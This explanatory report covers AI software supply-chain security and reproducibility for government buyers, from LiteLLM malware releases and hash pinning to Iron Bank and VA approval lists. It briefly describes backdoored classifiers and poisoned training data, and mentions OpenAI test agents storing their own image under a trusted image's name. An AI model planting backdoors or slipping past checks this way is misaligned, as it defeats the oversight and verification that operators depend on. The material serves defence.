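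A language model can give different answers to the same question even when its "temperature" is set to 0, which makes it always pick the likeliest next word. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Thinking Machines attributes this to changes in server load. A busy server processes more requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which numbers are added. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that chance differences in timing, a popular explanation, are not the main cause. Thinking Machines released code that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size.

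### Identical training, different models

During training, tiny differences can grow because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier 16 times with the same data, software and model of graphics chip. They also fixed the random seeds, the starting numbers that determine every deliberately random choice, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. The 16 models should have been identical, but their accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%.

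The differences were much larger for single categories. One model recognised 38.1% of the camels and another 90.5%. These percentages would fit 8 and 19 correct answers out of 21, so the gap may be based on very few pictures. Still, a ministry concerned with one rare disease should not assume that a stable overall score means stable results for that disease.

When the researchers let the seeds vary as well, the accuracy of one small network ranged from 87.8% to 98.6%, even after they excluded runs that had failed completely. Of 901 researchers and practitioners who answered a survey, 83.8% did not know, or were not sure, that software and hardware alone could make identical runs differ. Pham and colleagues mention a published method that improved a network's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the 2.9 points by which that network's accuracy varied between identical runs.

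Fixing the random seed removes only a small part of the variation between training runs. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) compared 50 training runs that shared a seed with runs that used different seeds. Variation from the graphics chip alone produced 74% to 87% of the full spread in scores. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) found that variation in low-level libraries can matter as much as starting from completely different weights. Training seems to magnify almost any difference, however small, so removing one source of variation leaves nearly the same spread.

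A builder can force the additions into a fixed order, but the code then runs more slowly. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that training a small model 1,000 times produced 1,000 different sets of weights. A repeatable training run took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18, though the slowdown may differ for other models. Even with a fixed order, a library with a silent bug can give the same wrong answer every time.

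In the largest recent study, *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) tested how bad an unlucky run can be. They ran 186 experiments 100 times each on fixed software and hardware, changing only the random seed. Models that forecast quantities over time, such as traffic or weather, had nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as image classifiers. Image classifiers with good average scores did not necessarily give consistent results. Most earlier studies used three to ten runs, too few to show how often rare bad runs occur. An office that trained a model once in each of two frameworks and approved the framework with the better score might be choosing by luck.

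### The same weights in two programs

Rounding has become a practical problem for companies that train language models by reinforcement learning. The model generates answers to, say, mathematics problems, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Usually a fast program such as vLLM generates the answers, and a separate training program recalculates how likely each word was. Both programs load the same weights, so they should calculate the same probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three reasons why they don't: different kernels, a different order of addition and different numerical precision.

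The disagreement is usually small but occasionally extreme. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found gaps of up to 1.0 in the probability of a single token, which means one program gave the token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0.

Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) showed in *Where Rounding Happens Matters* that such gaps can ruin training. They ran each of the two programs with and without a compiler. Training was stable when both programs used a compiler or neither did. When only one did, the model improved at first and then lost accuracy.

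The compiler changes when the program rounds. Suppose a program keeps two digits and multiplies 1.24 by 4. If it rounds first, it calculates 1.2 × 4 = 4.8. If the compiler merges the two steps, the program calculates 1.24 × 4 = 4.96 and then rounds to 5.0.

Ke and colleagues found three calculations in which the programs rounded at different points. Changing only the one that tells the model where each word stands in the text prevented the collapse in all four models they tested, and slowed the training calculations by about 2% at most. The change removed only 3% to 22% of the disagreement between the programs in the three models where they measured it, so the programs did not have to match exactly to prevent the collapse. Making only one of the other two calculations more precise increased the disagreement in two of those three models. All four models belong to the Qwen family or derive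 from it, so other designs may have different weak points.

### A compiler fault at Anthropic

In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described how similar problems had reached customers of its Claude models. Users had complained of worse answers since early August, and the company found three separate faults. The largest published figures are for a fault unrelated to arithmetic, which sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

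The third fault was in a compiler for Google's TPU chips, on which Anthropic runs some of its models. Claude writes each word by calculating a probability for every candidate and choosing among the most likely. The models calculated these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time, so steps that should have identified the same word as most likely sometimes did not. In a simplified case, one step might calculate the highest probability as 0.4012 and set that as the cutoff for the next step. If the next step has rounded the same word's probability to 0.400, it discards the most likely word.

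In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that the most likely word sometimes vanished, and had added a workaround. In late August 2025, it fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug. Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most likely words quickly, and the bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could come or go depending on which operations ran before it and whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

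Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the change from that model on 4 September. It withdrew the change from Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that matched the bug. Its usual tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often reaches a good answer despite a single bad word. The company replaced the approximate method with an exact one and began developing more sensitive tests, which it planned to run continuously on the systems that customers use. The work took weeks even though Anthropic has engineers who can trace a fault into a compiler, and a ministry with the same symptoms would probably have blamed the model.

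### What an approved name covers

A government that approves tools by name can consider whether their developers investigate and fix wrong results, and PyTorch's response to AlignGuard's 23 bugs counts in its favour. But most sensible lists would have allowed TensorFlow, RLlib and PyTorch, and approval would not have prevented any of the three failures that Krometis and Snyder describe. In two of them, the same version of the same framework gave good or bad results depending on a setting. Approving particular versions could exclude the RLlib bug, but only after somebody had found it.

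Approving two tools separately also does not show that they work together. Ke and colleagues' training collapsed although both programs ran normally, and an approval naming both would not have included the compiler setting that determined whether training collapsed. Security flaws in individual operations may likewise matter in one configuration and not in another.

The ministry therefore has to test its own classifier with the settings, chips and batch sizes that it will use in service, and test it again after each update. A drop to 50% would be obvious, but a library error that lowers accuracy by two points could easily go unnoticed, because a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% will usually score between 86% and 94% on 200 test leaves. The ministry would learn more by running the same weights on the same leaves before and after the update and looking at every leaf whose label has changed.

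## What can be checked before a component is used?

Testing the classifier on known leaves shows whether it works, but the ministry has to install the software first, and malware can steal credentials within moments of installation. Before installing a file, the ministry can check whether it has changed since last time, who vouches for it, how it was built, what it contains and whether it resembles known malware. Each check answers only one of these questions, so a harmful component can pass several. The ministry can also limit what the file could reach in case the checks miss something.

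### Is it the same file as before?

A hash is a fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's contents. The most common kind, SHA-256, is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file. Changing one letter in the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Hash pinning means recording a file's hash once and refusing any later file whose hash is different.

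For the leaf classifier, the ministry might pin jinja2, the text tool that PyTorch needs. Its entry in the list of packages would look like this, though a real hash is longer:

`jinja2==3.1.6 --hash=sha256:9c41…07e2`

When pip reaches this line, it downloads version 3.1.6, calculates the file's hash and compares it with the recorded one. If the hashes differ, pip stops before installing the file. Some entries need several hashes, because many projects publish separate files for different kinds of computer. Singh counted seven installable files for LiteLLM 1.107.0.

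Jinja2 in turn needs MarkupSafe and accepts almost any recent version. If the ministry could pin Jinja2 alone, pip would check that file and then fetch the newest MarkupSafe unchecked. An attacker who had hijacked MarkupSafe could include a startup file, which would run the next time anyone started Python. Pip therefore requires a hash for every package, including transitive dependencies, once any entry has one, and the installation fails if a hash is missing. During the March attack, a user on Python's discussion forum pointed out in *liteLLM compromised?* that LiteLLM can also be installed as a dependency, so a team could have had it without choosing it.

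Even a basic PyTorch installation contains about 20 Python packages, so developers usually use a tool to write the complete list, called a lock file. PyPI recommends several such tools, including uv and pip-compile. PyPI also warns that a popular shortcut, `pip freeze`, records only names and versions.

Pinning a version number, even without a hash, would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases, because the attackers published them under new numbers. The hash matters when someone replaces the file behind a familiar name. OpenAI's test agents did this when they stored their own software image under a trusted image's name, and a machine that checked a recorded hash would have refused it. For the same reason, Cornelißen advises Docker users to request images by hash instead of by a label such as "latest".

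A pin shows only that the file has not changed since someone recorded its hash. If the ministry had made its lock file at 11:00 UTC on 24 March, it would have recorded the hash of LiteLLM 1.82.8, and pip would have accepted the credential stealer as the correct file. On 27 March, LiteLLM published hashes for the releases it had audited, so users could compare their recorded hashes with them.

Pinning a component to one version also blocks later fixes. After the October attack, LiteLLM told users to stay on version 1.106.2 or earlier for the time being. But Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* ("LiteLLM v1.107.0 supply-chain attack"), notes that the company was already sending its enterprise customers a fix for a different flaw, which it planned to make public on 27 October. Users who followed the advice and then forgot to upgrade would have avoided the stealer but remained exposed to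 the other flaw.

PyPI also recommends setting the installer to ignore new versions for a waiting period, such as three days. A wait of that length would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM releases, which PyPI removed within three hours. Security fixes are an exception, because waiting leaves a known flaw open. Two widely used update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security fixes by default.

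Waiting to install a new release helps only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. FutureSearch discovered the March attack because its machine crashed, and if everyone had waited three days, the crash would have come three days later. Automatic scanners reduce this problem because they don't rely on an infection to detect malware. SafeDep's scanner found the malicious agent-framework releases this way.

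### Who vouches for it, and how was it built?

A file's maker signs it with a private key that nobody else should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key's holder signed this exact file. The signature doesn't show whether the holder was the maker or had read the code.

A provenance attestation is a signed statement that a file with a certain hash came from a certain source and build process. PyPI pairs attestations with Trusted Publishing, a system in which a project tells PyPI which automated process may publish its releases. That process receives a short-lived token, so there is no permanent token to steal. According to PyPI, attestations also help users notice when a release did not come through the project's usual process.

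This could expose an attacker who uploads files with a stolen token, as happened to LiteLLM in March. But LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing only after that attack. Its earlier releases presumably had no attestations, so users would not have found it odd that the malicious ones had none.

By October LiteLLM had much better defences. Park lists a separate repository for releases, Trusted Publishing and signed Docker images. The attacker got past them by making the genuine pipeline fetch its source code from `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of `BerriAI/litellm`, so the malicious version carried a valid signature.

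An attestation could have helped if it had named the source repository as well as the pipeline, and if users' software had checked that name against the expected one, since a person could easily have missed the extra hyphen. An attacker with the owner's token could still have put the harmful code in the real repository, but more people would have had a chance to see it there.

Attestations can also help investigators after an attack. Markovic (2026), in *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, reports that the attacker used a third GitHub account to delete records of the release process. A signed attestation stored elsewhere would survive such a deletion.

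Signing a model works much the same way. A model usually consists of several files, so the signing tool calculates a hash for each one, lists the hashes and signs the list. If someone later swaps the weights, the settings or the accompanying code, the check fails.

Model signing is still fairly new, and reliable figures on its use are hard to find. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a common tool for it in 2025, and NVIDIA signs models in its catalogue. But Hugging Face does not require signatures, and the usual loading functions don't check for them, so most people who download a model probably never verify a signature.

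### What is inside?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of a product's components. It is most useful after a component is found to be flawed. If researchers find a serious flaw in MarkupSafe, for example, a ministry with an SBOM for each of its systems can search them all for the package in minutes, including for copies installed as transitive dependencies. But an SBOM won't list packages that a build machine added after the inventory was made.

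On 29 July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from other countries updated their general advice in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The advice applies to all software, but the Australian edition (2026) notes that AI systems may need additional elements.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had already proposed such additions in May. CISA wrote them with its counterparts in Germany, Italy, France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Japan, in collaboration with the European Commission. The document describes 50 elements in seven groups:

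| Group | Elements | What an entry for the leaf classifier might record |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory itself | 10 | who wrote it, when and with which tool |
| The whole system | 9 | its components, its purpose and the path of a farmer's photograph through it |
| Models | 13 | the pretrained model it started from, that model's maker and licence, and a hash of the weights |
| Datasets | 10 | ImageNet and the inspectors' photographs, and how people labelled them |
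| Infrastructure | 2 | the software needed to run it, and a link to a list of the hardware |
| Security | 4 | access controls, and where to look up known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | resistance to manipulation, uptime and speed |

The document puts frameworks under both the whole system and infrastructure, so two suppliers could list PyTorch in different places. Its examples of performance measures include uptime and response time but not accuracy, so an inventory can be complete without showing how often a classifier is right.

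An SBOM also depends on the knowledge and honesty of whoever writes it. An author without access to the model file may enter its hash as "unknown", and an outsider can rarely confirm a list of training data. The working group considered including how much a system can decide by itself, which would help estimate the damage from a compromised AI agent. It left this out because countries may handle it differently.

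The working group calls these elements "not mandatory" and adds that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient by itself, because organisations have to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. The French agency ANSSI expects the list to change as AI develops, according to its announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis contrasts this voluntary approach with parallel duties under the EU's AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. A government can make the elements binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

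### Does it match known trouble?

A vulnerability scanner compares the software versions on a machine with a database of known flaws. It can detect that the ministry's copy of PyTorch is too old, but it would have passed LiteLLM 1.82.8 until someone reported the malware and published an advisory.

A malware scanner looks at the contents of the files, so it can catch a release that nobody has reported yet. It has to scan the files that people install. In October, the source archive on PyPI left out the folder with the harmful code, while the installable files listed all three additions. One of them was a 12-byte startup file that contained only the words "import cook". A rule that flagged any new startup file would have caught it, but it would also have raised some false alarms, because legitimate packages use such files too.

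A scanner is also a component that someone else wrote, and attackers can hijack it, as they did with Trivy. An organisation can reduce this risk by running its scanners on machines that hold no publishing keys.

### What could it reach?

Isolation limits the damage if the other checks fail. The ministry could run the leaf classifier in an environment that holds no passwords and cannot open connections to the internet, but still receives photographs through the serving software. Malware in one of the classifier's libraries would then have little to steal and no easy way to send it out.

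LiteLLM is harder to isolate, because a gateway has to hold the keys to AI services and connect to those services over the internet. The ministry could still limit its connections to the addresses of the companies whose models it uses. The October stealer sent its data to a domain that differed from LiteLLM's own only in its ending. According to Park, that domain was registered eight days before the attack. An administrator might have overlooked it in a log, but an exact list of permitted addresses would have blocked it.

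Such a list can have gaps. The second program in the October release read its server's address from a file on GitHub, a site that many organisations allow. It still had to contact that server to download more code, so a strict list would have blocked the download.

### The joint guidance of March 2026

Official advice now covers most of these safeguards. The Australian Cyber Security Centre first published its guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 and released a revised version on 5 March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The centre's list of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), shows that the new version added advice on testing models' performance and on quarantining outside data. The guidance divides an AI system into five kinds of component:

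| Component | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Data | use reputable sources, check hashes and signatures, and test outside datasets on a separate system first |
| Models | prefer file formats that cannot run code, keep a register of tested versions, and repeat the tests over time |
| Software | verify files, scan them for malware, keep an SBOM, install patches and grant only the permissions needed |
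| Infrastructure and hardware | require signed drivers and firmware, and separate AI machines from other parts of the network |
| Third-party services | examine the supplier's security, and agree in the contract who is responsible for what |

It also recommends that organisations require an AI SBOM or equivalent documents from their suppliers, but each organisation decides which measures to put first. The disclaimer in the copy from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, states that the material is general and not legal advice.

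According to the guidance, hashes and signatures verify a file only against its source and do not reveal changes made before publication, as happened in the October attack. The guidance also warns that the effectiveness of security tools for AI "can be hard to verify", and the poor results of several pickle scanners support this.

The guidance is too optimistic about safer loading. It says that safe formats and weights-only loading "rarely have significant downsides", but Kellas and colleagues found that weights-only loading blocks many harmless models. The recommendation is still sound, but an office that expects no trouble may turn off the protection when a model fails to load.

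### The safeguards against four cases

The table assumes that an organisation had each safeguard in place before the attack and used it properly.

| Safeguard | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Unsafe pickle file | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash pin to an earlier version | keeps it out | keeps it out | detects a later swap only | detects a later swap only |
| Signature | probably none to check | valid, so no protection | shows who signed it, not whether it is safe | shows who signed it, not whether it is safe |
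| Provenance attestation | probably none to compare | would name the genuine pipeline | does not show what the file runs | does not show the trigger |
| SBOM | helps find affected machines | helps find affected machines | identifies the file, not its commands | may list the training data |
| Vulnerability scan | misses it until an advisory appears | misses it until an advisory appears | finds flaws in the loader, not a malicious file | misses it |
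| Malware scan | may catch it | may catch it | catches many, with false alarms | misses it |
| Three-day wait | keeps it out | keeps it out | helps if someone reports the file in time | little help |
| Safe format or restricted loading | not relevant | not relevant | blocks most attacks | no help |
| Isolation | limits theft | limits theft | limits theft | does not correct the answers |

The best safeguards against the two LiteLLM releases were also among the easiest to use. In October, a user pinned to version 1.106.2 was protected without having to know about the attack, because pip would not have requested 1.107.0. Someone who installed the newest version and checked its signature would have done more work and still received the stealer.

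A pin gives no such protection when an organisation chooses a component for the first time. The organisation has no earlier version of its own to go back to, so it has to rely on the waiting period, the scanners and other people's records. The same is true of a model from an unknown maker, whose first version may already contain harmful code or a backdoor.

### What no current check establishes

No check in the table can show that a package has no undiscovered flaws, or that an honest maintainer won't hand the project to a dishonest one. Most importantly, none can show that a model has no backdoor. If the supplier of the leaf classifier trained it to pass any plant with a yellow square beside it, the hash would show only that the ministry received that model unaltered, and the signature only that the supplier signed it. An attacker could also have created the backdoor without the supplier's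 knowledge by poisoning the training data. An inventory that names a dataset of millions of documents would look the same if 250 of them were poisoned.

The March guidance suggests several ways to reduce this risk. Repeated performance tests can reveal that a model has changed, but they miss a trigger that does not appear in the test photographs. Removing some of a model's weights or training it further can weaken a backdoor, but the TrojAI programme found that this may not remove it.

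Another suggested check is a reproducible build, in which the maker publishes the model's inputs and build instructions, and the user builds the model and compares its hash with the published one. This works for ordinary software, but training the same model twice usually gives different weights unless the user makes the computer perform every addition in the same order. For a large model, the user would also have to pay to repeat the entire training run. Even a match would show only that the published inputs produced the model, and those inputs could themselves be poisoned.

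The most useful suggestion for the ministry may be to compare models trained on different data. Suppose it runs two classifiers that each label 90% of ordinary leaves correctly and make unrelated mistakes. They disagree whenever exactly one is wrong, so an inspector who looked at every disagreement would examine 18% of photographs (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). If one classifier had the backdoor, the other would still recognise about 90% of the diseased plants with a yellow square, and the inspector would see those.

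The guidance says this may be impractical for lower-risk uses, since the ministry would have to build and run two systems. The method also fails if both classifiers started from the same pretrained model, because both could have inherited the same backdoor.

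## How does a government approve AI software for its own use?

A government with hundreds of software teams cannot expect every team to carry out all these checks, so a central office often assesses a product once and shares the result. The main American schemes treat frameworks such as PyTorch like any other software, alongside databases and web servers. Some agencies keep separate lists of chatbots that staff may use, but these are finished products, not tools for building models. Russia's collection of trusted frameworks is probably the closest thing to a government list of only model-building tools.

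### The Veterans Affairs list

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals, pays benefits and maintains cemeteries for former members of the armed forces. It has more than 6,000 approved IT tools, and anyone can look them up in its approved-tools list, the Technical Reference Model. In May 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs used five verdicts:

| Verdict | What it means for staff |
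|---|---|
| Approved | They may use the product |
| Approved with constraints | They may use it within limits that the entry sets out |
| Unapproved | They may use it only under a signed plan of action and milestones |
| Divest | Projects that use it must plan to stop |
| Prohibited | They may not use it under any circumstances |

The VA treats software that is missing from the list as unapproved. A team that needs an unlisted library can still get it by requesting an assessment or by persuading a senior official's representative to sign a plan of action and milestones, which describes a weakness, what the team will do about it and by when. The VA now uses these plans instead of the waivers it once granted for unapproved software.

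Subject specialists in the group that manages the list assess the software. Their decisions apply to particular versions as well as to products. In the Reddit post *VA's Technical Reference Model… and other "approved software lists"*, BasuraBarataBlanca mentions that the entries for open-source tools summarise the approved versions and their constraints.

A list that approves software by version can favor vulnerable versions over fixed ones when it falls out of date. Suppose an entry approved PyTorch only up to version 2.5. Every approved version would contain the flaw that let a model file run commands despite weights-only loading, while using version 2.6.0, which fixed it, would require a signed plan. PyTorch went from version 2.6 to 2.14 in less than two years, so someone would have to review the entry every few months.

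The "divest" verdict gives projects some warning, because an entry can show when the VA expects the product to become unapproved. This would suit software such as TorchServe, which its developers no longer maintain.

### A request to use PyTorch

Suppose a VA hospital wants to use PyTorch, which is not yet on the list, to build a classifier that sorts photographs of wounds by how well they are healing. The team submits a request through the list's website, and an analyst starts collecting information about PyTorch.

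An email from 2019 gives an idea of what the analyst might ask. A consultant at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton was vetting GNU Octave, a free program for numerical calculation, and sent its developers nine questions. Jankowski (2019), in *US Department of Veterans Affairs use of GNU Octave*, shared them on a mailing list. They covered:

- the licence and the supported operating systems
- components that come only with the product, other software it needs, and separate products packaged with it
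- version numbers and major release dates for the past three years
- what data the product stores, where, and whether it can encrypt them
- where the product is hosted and whether it uses the cloud

Some of these questions would be easy to answer for PyTorch, which has an open-source licence and runs wherever the hospital installs it. The question about other software is harder, because a complete answer would include sympy, jinja2, NVIDIA's compiled packages and everything those packages depend on. If the VA applied its rule about unlisted software literally, the hospital would also need an approval or a signed plan for mpmath, which most of the team has probably never heard of.

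None of the nine questions covers known vulnerabilities, who can publish a new version or whether releases are signed. The VA may have checked these separately, and its questions may have changed since 2019. Still, LiteLLM's developers could have given almost the same answers for version 1.106.2 and the hijacked version 1.107.0, apart from the version number and date.

Suppose the specialists approve PyTorch with constraints, perhaps allowing only certain versions. The hospital still can't put its classifier into service, because the VA warns that being on the list "is not an approval to implement". The team has to consult its local security officer and the people who run the computers where it wants to install PyTorch. It also needs a review of whether disabled people can use the finished product, which the list's assessment doesn't cover.

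The classifier will also need an authority to operate, either its own or one covering a larger system that includes it. An authority to operate is a senior official's decision to accept the risk of running a system, based on an assessment of its security.

At the VA, that assessment is often less independent than it should be. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) found that the department's independent assessors could examine only a small portion of the systems due for authorisation each year. The auditors had previously found that people who were not independent of a system did its continuing self-assessments. The accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen examined 24 systems for the audit between April and October 2025 but did not evaluate the list of approved tools.

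The VA rejected all 19 of the audit's recommendations, saying that much of the work was already under way or finished. It argued that federal standards do not require an independent assessor to evaluate every security control before an official authorises a system. The auditors agreed that the VA could concentrate on the most important risks, but they had seen no evidence that its independent assessors were doing so. The VA's argument doesn't really answer the criticism, which was about who does the assessments and how many systems they cover. The hospital's classifier could go into service after a security assessment by people who helped to build or run it.

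### How Iron Bank builds a container

After the VA approves a product, VA staff still have to get a copy from somewhere. A hardened repository supplies the copy. The US Defense Department's repository, Iron Bank, offers more than 1,000 containers, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Containers are the same kind of bundle as LiteLLM's Docker images. The service is free, and people outside the department can register to use or contribute to it.

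The contributor, who may be a software company, a volunteer or a government team, does most of the hardening. A container goes through these steps:

1. The contributor rebuilds the application on top of a basic operating-system image that Iron Bank has made.
2. The contributor lists every file to download from outside, with its address and hash. Iron Bank's automated pipeline fetches the files and builds the container without an internet connection, so the build cannot quietly download anything else.
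3. The pipeline scans the container for known vulnerabilities, viruses, unsafe settings and passwords that someone has left in a file.
4. The pipeline produces an SBOM, signs the container and, as Iron Bank's *Understanding the Pipeline* explains, publishes it along with the scan results.
5. The contributor fixes or explains the problems that the scanners found. Iron Bank's *Getting Started* describes a final review by the repository's own hardening team.

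This process combines hash pinning, an inventory, a signature and several kinds of scan, which few teams would manage to set up themselves. But Iron Bank does not analyse the source code, or run or test the containers it builds, so a version of PyTorch that silently calculated the wrong gradients could pass every step.

### Same-day updates

Iron Bank rebuilds its containers every 24 hours with the latest operating-system packages. According to its *Overview*, it also checks them for new problems every 12 hours and requires contributors to submit each new version of an application by the day of its public release.

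This protects users against known flaws but makes it hard to use a waiting period. If a contributor's update tool had picked up LiteLLM 1.107.0 while it was on PyPI, neither the hash check nor the vulnerability scanners would have stopped it. The virus scanner might have caught the stealer. The build has no internet connection, so the stealer couldn't have sent anything out at that stage, but it could have started stealing once somebody ran the container elsewhere.

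A three-day wait would probably have prevented this, but it would have broken the same-day rule. A human reviewer might not have intervened in time, because Iron Bank makes updates available before contributors have explained all the findings. The department could reduce the conflict by requiring same-day submission only for versions that fix a security flaw.

### Exceptions and deadlines

Iron Bank uses the term "finding" for each problem a scanner reports. Contributors cannot always fix a finding immediately, since the repair may depend on another project, so they can file a justification instead. Iron Bank asks them to state which version will contain the patch, when they expect it, and which packages link the application to the flawed one in the dependency chain. If the flaw is in MarkupSafe, for example, jinja2 may have to allow the repaired version before a PyTorch container can use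 it.

Iron Bank's *Acceptance Baseline Criteria* sets these deadlines:

| Severity of the finding | Justify within | Fix or reduce the risk within |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5 days | 15 days |
| High | 10 days | 35 days |
| Medium | 30 days | 180 days |
| Low | 60 days | 360 days |

A contributor can meet the first deadline with a good justification, but not the second. If they miss the second, Iron Bank marks the container non-compliant, but people can still download it. People can also download archived versions, because some military programmes cannot upgrade to the newest version.

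Iron Bank's staff can make exceptions for particular products. Istio, which manages traffic between programs, has to run with full administrator rights. The staff accept this for Istio but would refuse most other containers that needed the same rights.

### PyTorch's record in Iron Bank

In late 2025, Iron Bank's monitoring reported 33 new findings in its container for PyTorch 2.6.0. Iron Bank's record, *chore(findings): opensource/pytorch*, shows that 30 came from binutils, a set of tools for building programs, and three from Python and pip, so none was in PyTorch itself.

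The number of findings overstates the problem. Two scanners often reported the same flaw, and one of them counted it separately for two parts of binutils, so ten flaws produced 30 findings. The two findings in pip are the same flaw under different identifiers. Without the duplicates, there are 12 flaws, none rated higher than medium. Where the record includes an estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw, that chance is 0.02% or less.

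A contributor could respond by submitting an updated container or justifying the findings. Iron Bank's staff review either response and return it with comments if they reject it. Under the deadlines above, the contributor had 30 days to justify the medium findings and 60 days for the low ones.

The record for the version that runs on graphics chips, also titled *chore(findings): opensource/pytorch*, contains 12 findings from five flaws, again all outside PyTorch. Both records include only new findings, so PyTorch may have had older ones.

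The first record also contains a warning that version 2.6.0 had reached end of life and a request for the contributor to update it. This warning probably matters more than the 33 findings. PyTorch's developers normally release fixes in new versions, so a team that justified every finding but stayed on 2.6.0 would miss later fixes.

Even a compliant container does not have official permission to run. Iron Bank publishes a risk score and supporting evidence, but it "does not authorize or approve containers", so each programme decides whether to accept the risk. A container can become available before Iron Bank staff have reviewed every finding, unless it belongs to Big Bang, a standard set of software for running military applications. A team that finds PyTorch in the catalogue should therefore check how thoroughly it has been reviewed.

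### Other ways to steer staff

Some US government bodies influence what people install mainly by making one choice convenient. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory keeps its own copies of PyTorch and also installs the framework with some versions of Python. For its ordinary processors, the laboratory lists PyTorch 2.4.0 with Python 3.12.2 and PyTorch 2.7.0 with Python 3.13.2. Unless the laboratory has patched version 2.4.0, that copy still has the loading flaw that PyTorch fixed in 2.6.0, so whether users of the installed copies are exposed to the flaw depends on which version of Python they use.

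An agency may withdraw software for reasons other than security. In March 2025 the Defense Department's supercomputing programme (HPCMP) removed Anaconda, a popular collection of Python and scientific packages, from its standard software environment and told people to stop using it. HPCMP's *Mandatory Anaconda to Miniforge Transition* explains that Anaconda requires a paid licence on these machines. Its replacement, Miniforge, is free and works in much the same way, but it gets its packages from a channel that volunteers maintain, so the switch also changed whom users have to trust.

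The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance, takes a more general approach. Its Technical Reference Architecture sets principles such as giving each program only the permissions it needs. CMS names products mainly to describe what it already has, and naming a product does not mean CMS prefers it. These principles go out of date more slowly than a list of versions, but each project has to decide for itself whether PyTorch meets them.

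### Cloud authorisations and suppliers' labels

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services, which suppliers run on their own or rented computers, so that many agencies can reuse one assessment. The term "FedRAMP approved" therefore makes sense for an AI tool only if the tool is a cloud service. Each agency still decides whether to use the service for its own purposes.

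If the VA hospital ran its wound classifier on an authorised cloud, the authorisation would cover the cloud company's service but not the copy of PyTorch that the hospital's team installed there. A language model that staff use over the internet may need a FedRAMP authorisation, while the same model on the hospital's own server would not.

A supplier can also give its software an official-sounding label. NVIDIA's *Currently Designated "Government Ready" Software* includes its PyTorch package, its programs for serving models and its graphics drivers. NVIDIA says that the PyTorch container's operating system follows the Defense Department's security configuration guides, known as STIGs, and that the container supports federal cryptography standards.

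These are useful properties, and an agency could check them. Iron Bank applies lighter security settings to most of its containers so that more people can use them, so NVIDIA's version may be more strictly configured. But NVIDIA applies the label itself, and the label doesn't authorize anyone to run the software. It covers only the versions for x86 processors, the kind in most servers, although NVIDIA also sells machines with Arm processors. The label concerns the framework and its operating system, so it is not evidence that a model the hospital downloads is free of backdoors.

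### The end of a common security promise

From 2022, White House policy required agencies to get signed statements from suppliers that they followed secure development practices. These security attestations cover a company's working methods, unlike a provenance attestation, which covers one file. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, withdrew the requirement in January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05, arguing that the process had put paperwork ahead of security.

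Each agency must now decide what evidence it needs based on the risk. It may still ask for the old form, and it can require suppliers by contract to provide an SBOM on request. Agencies with good security staff can ask suppliers of AI software more relevant questions than those on the form, but other agencies may ask for less. A supplier may also have to meet different demands from different agencies.

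The change makes little direct difference to PyTorch. The old requirement did not apply to open-source software that an agency downloaded itself, or to open-source components inside a commercial product. PyTorch's developers therefore did not have to sign, although a company selling a product that contained PyTorch did.

### What Congress ordered for the military

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (US Congress, 2025), part of the annual defence act, requires the Defense Department to develop and implement a department-wide security policy specifically for AI. It became law on 18 December 2025 and gave the department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to do so.

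The policy must address altered models, supply-chain attacks, instructions that trick a language model, and "model serialization attacks", such as pickle files that run commands. It must also set standards for testing and monitoring AI systems and for training staff. Before the act, the Department of Defense already had a guide to managing the cybersecurity risks of AI, which gives separate priorities for the infrastructure and for the model.

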